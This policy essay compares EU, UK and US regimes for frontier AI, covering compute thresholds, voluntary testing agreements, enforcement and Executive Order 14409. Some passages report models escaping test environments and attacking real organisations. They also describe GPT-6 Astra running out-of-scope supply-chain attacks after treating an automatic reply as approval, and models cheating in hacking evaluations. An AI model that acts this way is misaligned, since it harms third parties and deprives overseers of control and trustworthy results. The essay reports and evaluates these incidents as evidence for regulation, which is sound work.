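Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice provides much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duties and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

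A signatory to the safety chapter writes a framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. For each model, it identifies the risks, tests for them, decides whether they are acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report, normally by the time of release. Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar sequence. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

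The Code also requires signatories to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen.

The Code's eighth commitment extends to a company's internal organization. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing independent assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats this commitment as the part most in need of clarification, and so gives it a legal analysis and a detailed checklist.

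Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing has a practical benefit because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

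It is harder to tell how much the Code has changed what companies do. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* suggests that Anthropic followed the Code's approach when it limited its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners because of the model's hacking abilities. The Code's measures do include staged access, but Anthropic had its own policy and reasons for caution, so the decision is weak evidence that the Code works.

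### The guidelines of July 2025

The Commission published its guidelines on the scope of these duties on 18 July 2025. They are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

They first had to define a general-purpose model, for which the Act sets no numerical threshold. Under the test described in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The figure is based on a recital that mentions models with at least a billion parameters trained on large amounts of data. By the standard formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission's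 eight worked examples have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

The threshold proposed in an April 2025 draft was 10^22, which would have covered many more small developers. The 10^23 figure is only indicative. PYMNTS reports that a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition, however much compute it used, because it cannot perform a wide range of tasks.

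Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Without this limit, every firm that fine-tuned Llama on its own customer letters might have become a provider. Often the company does not know the original figure because the developer has kept it secret. It may then use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The rule is simple to apply, but it relies on the weakest part of the case for compute thresholds, because a modification that uses far less than a third of the original compute can remove a model's safeguards.

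Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, so a provider must add up the computation from its training stages. The American proposal left this point unclear. The guidelines follow the Act's recital in counting broadly, including the computation used to generate synthetic data. A provider may use an estimate if it believes the figure is accurate to within 30%.

Even if the operations used to generate a trillion tokens of synthetic data were counted, the 8-billion-parameter model would remain far below 10^25. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B would use about 8 × 10^23 operations to generate that many tokens. Adding all of them to the smaller model's own training would bring its total to about 1.5 × 10^24.

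### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

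The AI Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk uses but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for certain products built on such models, so a company that makes both a chatbot and the model behind it now mostly answers to one European supervisor for both.

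The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose law firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on the 26th, so Mätzler's date is more likely.

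One set of questions concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

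Reports disagree about how many companies received each set. Euractiv and Mondaq say more than 30 received the copyright set alone. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten companies received the safety set and about twenty the copyright set, including some from China. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that the Commission put the total number of recipients at more than 30. That roughly matches the sum of Virkkunen's figures, so the higher copyright figure is probably the total, reported by mistake.

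The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and it is not entirely clear what a company risks by ignoring one. Mondaq writes that the company could be fined up to the 3% maximum. Euractiv writes that the Commission would first send a second request and could fine the company for not answering that one. The title fits Euractiv's version better, since in EU competition law a company can leave a "simple" request unanswered without being fined.

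The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the whole office at about 145 people and cites an estimate that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150. EU pay scales make it hard to recruit people whom AI companies also want.

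Soares reports that before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". One of the organizers, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. Dagens PS reports that Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that the office would let news coverage set its priorities and devote all its resources to hacking and loss of control, neglecting other risks.

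### Are models in testing covered?

The headlines came from two sets of incidents in July. An autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face attack. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Both accounts may be true if the notification came after the post.

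The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, says the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The scientific panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since.

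Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market. If the official is right, whether the Act applies depends partly on the answer to the panel's question about effects in the EU.

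The text partly supports each side. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and an agent attacking a company over the internet is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development, and to the notification duty, which can begin before training ends. If the companies' lawyers are right, the Act would not cover the period when a developer first discovers what its most capable model can do.

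According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself because it does not want to depend only on what companies tell it. It is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

### Notifications and the future of the threshold

The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's public statements on enforcement do not make clear which providers have notified it of such a model. The AI Office evidently has a working idea of which providers qualify, because Mätzler reports that providers of these models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Virkkunen's figure of about ten companies is the best available indication of how many providers there are, although she described them as having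 the most advanced models and did not say that each had notified the Commission.

The threshold was still 10^25 operations at the beginning of December 2026, and the Commission appears not to have used its power to change it. The Commission did not mention a new threshold in its account of the scientific panel's November meeting, which dealt with evaluations and particular risks.

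## The United Kingdom: voluntary testing without a law

In November 2023, while the EU's negotiators were still arguing over foundation models, the British government opened an institute to test them and put off legislation. Three years later, Britain still has no law on frontier models. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI or AISI). It uses no compute threshold, and it has access to unreleased models only because their developers agree to provide it.

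### Why testing came first

A week before he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that only the organizations developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He nevertheless ruled out a quick law, calling Britain's decision "not to rush to regulate" a point of principle.

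The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* reports the more practical reasons he gave at the end of the summit. He said that legislation takes time and that a government has to know exactly what it is legislating for. The institute's tests would supply the evidence. He also said that binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually, so he was arguing for a law later, once testing had shown what it should contain.

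The UK government set out the institute's role in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper presented to Parliament. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The government gave three reasons for testing models itself: companies tested their models to no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and some tests touched on national security and needed secret knowledge that only governments have. The first tests would cover models' ability to help with weapons and cybercrime, their effects on society, the strength of their safeguards, and abilities that might let them escape human control.

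This took money and staff. The government had already put £100 million into the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, about as many people as the EU's model-evaluation unit had in August 2026. AISI's annual budget is now about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

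The policy paper gave the institute no powers to go with this money. The institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not certify any system as safe. The government also set no numerical threshold for the models it wanted to cover. It wanted to include narrow systems that could do great harm as well as "frontier AI", a term it admitted was contested and took to mean the cutting edge of the technology. This remit lets the institute examine a small biology model that no general compute threshold would catch. Such a vague scope would be a serious defect in a law, since a company could not tell whether it was covered, but it matters much less when nobody has a duty to comply.

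The government also acknowledged that the institute's research and evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". Most of those systems belonged to American companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California. The policy paper does not cite this dependence as a reason to avoid legislation. Still, it made confronting developers unattractive, because a company that resented British demands could withhold its unreleased models from the institute.

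### What companies agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley summit produced two agreements. Every country present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of AI, which did not commit anyone to testing. A smaller group, which Sunak (2023) described in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* as "like-minded governments and AI companies", agreed to work together on testing new models before release. They accepted that governments should share responsibility for external testing with the companies.

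The testing agreement was not legally binding. It set no deadline, no minimum level of access and no penalty for a company that released a model without submitting it for testing. But it went further than the White House commitments of July 2023, in which no company had promised to let a government test its models.

Six months later, Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that sixteen companies signed the commitments there on 21 May 2024, including Zhipu AI from China and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, and that others had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework setting out how it would assess its models and at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not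 keep the risk below that point.

That last promise leaves the company to decide where the point lies and whether its model has reached it. The commitments are voluntary, and no body enforces them. They also provide for less outside testing than the Bletchley agreement did. Signatories should consider the results of evaluations by outsiders, such as independent experts or their home governments, "as appropriate". An American company could therefore honour the Seoul text without ever giving the British institute a model, since its home government is the US government.

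According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, including the point at which a model's help with biological or chemical weapons would be unacceptable without safeguards. These international thresholds would have been based on capability, making them a possible alternative to the US and EU thresholds based on FLOP counts.

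*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or specified the abilities at which it would pause development. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. But a company's promise to stop is very hard to check if its framework has no clear stopping point.

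### The record of access

Within six months, there were doubts about whether companies would keep the Bletchley agreement. AISI said in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. But according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April that three of four major developers that had agreed to open their systems for such tests had not yet done so. Both accounts can be true if the early tests all involved the fourth company. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

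Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given these problems, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

Access improved later that year. The British and American institutes, which had agreed in April to test models jointly, examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published their findings on Sonnet on 19 November 2024, about four weeks after its release, and their findings on o1 on 18 December, about two weeks after its release. The developers may have learned something useful from the tests before release.

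AISI has since made the arrangement more regular, though it is still voluntary. In September 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 that autumn, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December, and in May 2026 announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities.

The clearest public dispute since 2024 concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, because it had released the model that March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that AISI was among the model's testers. The dispute was mostly about publication and was hard to resolve because no official body rules on whether a company has kept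 its commitments.

By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models in two years, according to the BBC. That total is a poor measure of early access, because the institute also tests models that are already public. If a developer publishes a model's weights, AISI can download them without permission. In July 2026 it and the American institute tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. In another comparison AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such results help a government prepare, but they come too late to influence the release, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

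### What a test shows that a compute figure cannot

AISI has measured models' hacking abilities since 2023 and has had to build harder tests as the models improved. Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's staff also found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Finding a general method took them minutes on one model and several hours on its successor.

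In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on a model Anthropic had announced on 7 April. The evaluation began with short, isolated puzzles in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable system. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. But a real intrusion requires dozens of such steps in the right order, across many machines.

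AISI therefore also used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The range, called "The Last Ones", reproduces a corporate network and requires a 32-step attack, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Each model worked alone and could process up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is more informative because it also includes progress in failed attempts.

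AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The result showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but did not show how it would perform against good defences. The model also failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range and never properly attempted the industrial part, so the failure is not clear evidence that it cannot attack industrial equipment.

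Performance kept improving as AISI let the model process more tokens, up to the 100-million limit. The same trained model can therefore be more dangerous when someone pays for a longer attempt. Compute thresholds miss this difference because they count only the operations used to train a model.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but the first successes on "Cooling Tower" are harder to attribute to luck. AISI concluded that testing a later version of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of what the best models can do.

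The September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra examined whether the model stays within its instructions. AISI tested it in a simulation before its public release, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off, and measured how often it carried out a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that others rely on) against targets outside its assigned scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

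GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state clearly that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

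The main weakness of the experiment is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. AISI said only that similar behaviour outside a simulation was "possible". The 29.2% figure therefore does not estimate how often customers would see such an attack, particularly as OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block it. The comparison between models is more reliable, and it showed that behaviour had worsened between generations, which a FLOP count would not have revealed. The comparison also required OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had to supply a version without its usual filters.

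By December AISI had built a much harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168 and 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. No human defenders were watching, the filters were again off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the range, cautioned that the result "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. Even so, the doubt AISI had expressed in April about well-defended networks had shrunk considerably.

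Tests of this kind carry risks that collecting compute declarations does not. In 2026 AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute runs such tests with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during the incident, and it tightened the security of its evaluations. It has also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so evaluators need to check scores against a record of what the model did.

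### The law that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In its first King's Speech, which set out the laws it planned to pass, the new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that legislation would come within the next year. It would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the institute more independent of ministers. The law would have been modest, keeping the existing system of tests but removing the companies' freedom to withdraw from it.

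The bill did not appear. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration, and some feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill in the next parliamentary session that also covered copyright, over which ministers were in a bitter dispute with musicians and writers. Adding copyright to a bill about a handful of developers gave it many more opponents.

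The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 contained no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one far broader than Kyle's original plan, with a single regulator, to address what it regarded as severe risks to human rights. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

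Supporters of delay can point out that the voluntary system has produced detailed public evidence, and that companies might share less with an institute that could use the information against them. A law written in 2023 might also have set a compute threshold that became outdated as quickly as the European one. Critics answer that a voluntary system fails when it is most needed, because a company with an alarming model has the strongest reason to withhold it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research charity, argued in 2024 that testing by agreement left companies in control of access and that the government's institute needed statutory powers to support its work.

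Sunak originally wanted to wait for evidence from testing before deciding what to require. AISI has now provided three years of that evidence, so this reason for waiting is much weaker. The remaining reasons mostly concern Britain's relations with Washington and with the companies, and more testing will not resolve them.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, did not take up the subject seriously until late November, after AISI wrote to him about the growing risks and a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. According to Associated Press, he told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reported that he accepted the existing approach might not always be enough. Tom Ough, a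 writer quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, gave him some credit for changing his mind but thought the delay reflected poorly on him.

Burnham's proposals were international and still voluntary for the companies. As set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". Its principles would include developers being open about risks and incidents, and independent experts checking how developers manage those risks. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. At home, the Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services.

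10 Downing Street also promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but its duties would fall on the likely victims of an attack. Hospitals, energy suppliers, data centres and IT contractors would face tougher security rules and have to report serious incidents within 24 hours. Burnham announced no equivalent duty for the companies that build the models. He asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

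## The United States, 2024–2026: voluntary testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

The American institute that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 alongside AISI also depends on developers' consent. It belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump's revocation of that order in January 2025 ended the duty to report large training runs, but the institute and its testing agreements remained in place.

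### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

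Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these memoranda are not legally binding. Either company could therefore have stopped supplying models without breaking a law. The announcement did not define a "major" new model by training compute, measured ability or anything else. With only two companies and one institute involved, the parties could agree on the meaning in conversation.

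Thirteen days later the Commerce Department published its proposed rule on training runs above 10^26 operations. For a short time it was pursuing both compulsory reports and voluntary tests, which would have complemented each other. Officials would have learned from the reports which large models were coming, and the institute could have checked some of the developers' own test results.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The institute and AISI published findings on Sonnet and o1 that autumn, but the agreements did not require the institute to do the same for later models.

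### From safety institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The full title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". According to CIO Dive, Lutnick said that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

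The work changed less than this language suggests. Lutnick still wanted the department to evaluate the capabilities of American and foreign AI systems and to find vulnerabilities and threats in them. CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing. The institute dropped "safety" from its name, as its British counterpart had four months earlier, and shifted its emphasis towards hacking, weapons and foreign competition.

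Congress has not established CAISI by law or given it powers. A commerce secretary can rename it and change its mission with a press release, as Lutnick did, and a future one could presumably close it. CAISI also cannot require a company to hand over a model. AISI has the same legal weakness, but the British government has promised it long-term funding.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The number of companies with announced government testing agreements was now five, including the developers of the best-known American models apart from Meta's.

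The announcement describes the tests in more detail than the 2024 announcement did. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

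By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a respectable number for a small office. Some were of advanced, unreleased models. The figure is for evaluations rather than models, and NIST does not say how many took place before release, which risks they covered or whether any developer changed its plans because of them.

The public may now learn even less. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order. The Standing is a small tracking site, and its account should be read with caution. It says that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations, whereas NIST said only that CAISI had completed that many. CAISI and AISI's findings on the Chinese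 model Kimi K3 became public afterwards, so any such instruction did not keep all of CAISI's findings from the public.

### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 made the White House reconsider how much it should leave to voluntary agreements. That spring, the press reported that officials were considering mandatory government review of the most capable models before release. This was a sharp change for an administration that had revoked a less demanding reporting requirement on its first day.

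The draft order was voluntary, but it would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while companies wanted 14. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the signing, saying he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which set the limit at 30 days.

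The order does not explain the choice of 30 days, which looks like a compromise between the draft and the industry's request. The difference matters a good deal to developers because a 90-day wait could have lasted as long as the gap between one model and its successor. Frontier companies had been releasing new models every few weeks or months, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit discussed below.

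Testers can run many existing tests in 30 days. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range, for example, took less than two days. But 30 days is a short time to notice an unfamiliar ability, build a new test for it, agree on a remedy with the developer and check that the remedy works. A 14-day limit would have left little time for anything except standard tests.

### What section 3 provides

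Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers to submit models.

The classified process determines how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's secret networks, decides whether a model qualifies. The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, among others. The section does not mention CAISI, which NIST had described four weeks earlier as industry's main contact for testing. NIST takes part only as an adviser,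 through the Commerce Secretary.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The partners' access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers have it. An earlier section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organizations that should get this kind of help.

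The 30 days are counted back from the date a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners, so the many news reports that describe the period as 30 days before release can be misleading. If trusted partners are due to get a model on 1 October, the government may have it from 1 September. The public might not get it until November, because the order sets no limit on how long trusted partners can have it before the public does.

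The scope is much narrower than in Biden's order, which also mentioned biological and chemical weapons and models that evade human control. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model, though CAISI could still test it by agreement.

Clause 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, a mandatory scheme would have needed either an existing statutory power, which the order does not invoke, or a new law, and courts would quickly have blocked a scheme that had neither. Biden's order, by contrast, named the Defense Production Act as the basis for its reporting duty.

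But clause 3(c) only tells officials how to read section 3. It leaves their powers under other laws untouched, as section 5 confirms. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5. This did not contradict the clause's wording, because Commerce relied on a different power. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) nevertheless calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the clause, and a company deciding whether to cooperate will probably care more about the result than about the wording.

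### Voluntary in practice?

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. According to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" on 8 July for a broad launch.

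The delay lasted twelve days, well under the 30-day limit. But the framework did not exist yet, so the restriction followed no published or completed procedure. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described a pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

Critics of different political leanings say the result is effectively licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally wants faster technological progress, makes much the same argument. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would become an involuntary preapproval system.

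No known rule makes it illegal to release a model without approval, and OpenAI could have refused the request, so this is not licensing in the strict sense. The critics are more persuasive about incentives, because OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's product off the market. Two cases in one month don't establish how the system treats every company, but they make it less clear how freely a company can refuse a "voluntary" request.

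### A secret capability threshold

Executive Order 14409 moved the United States from a public compute threshold to a capability threshold that almost nobody can read. Under Biden's order, a developer could estimate training compute before training as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, and check whether it exceeded 10^26 operations. Under Trump's order, a developer has to build the model and then ask the NSA whether it meets the threshold.

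The new approach measures hacking ability, which is what officials are worried about. A hacking test would not overlook a model because its training was efficient, as the European compute threshold overlooks DeepSeek-V3, and it would not include a large but mediocre model. The new threshold also does not automatically cover more companies as chips become cheaper.

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold also depends on how the test is run. Mythos Preview was better at hacking when AISI let it process more tokens, so the same model could fall below a threshold with a low token limit and above it with a higher one. If the testing method were public, outsiders could at least see which limit the testers used and argue about whether it was realistic.

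There are good reasons to keep test questions secret. If they leaked, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and realistic hacking problems might help attackers. These reasons apply less strongly to the rules for submitting a model, the length of the review or the process for appealing a designation. Whether to publish the score needed for designation is harder to decide, because doing so might reveal what the government considers dangerous or encourage developers to stop just below it.

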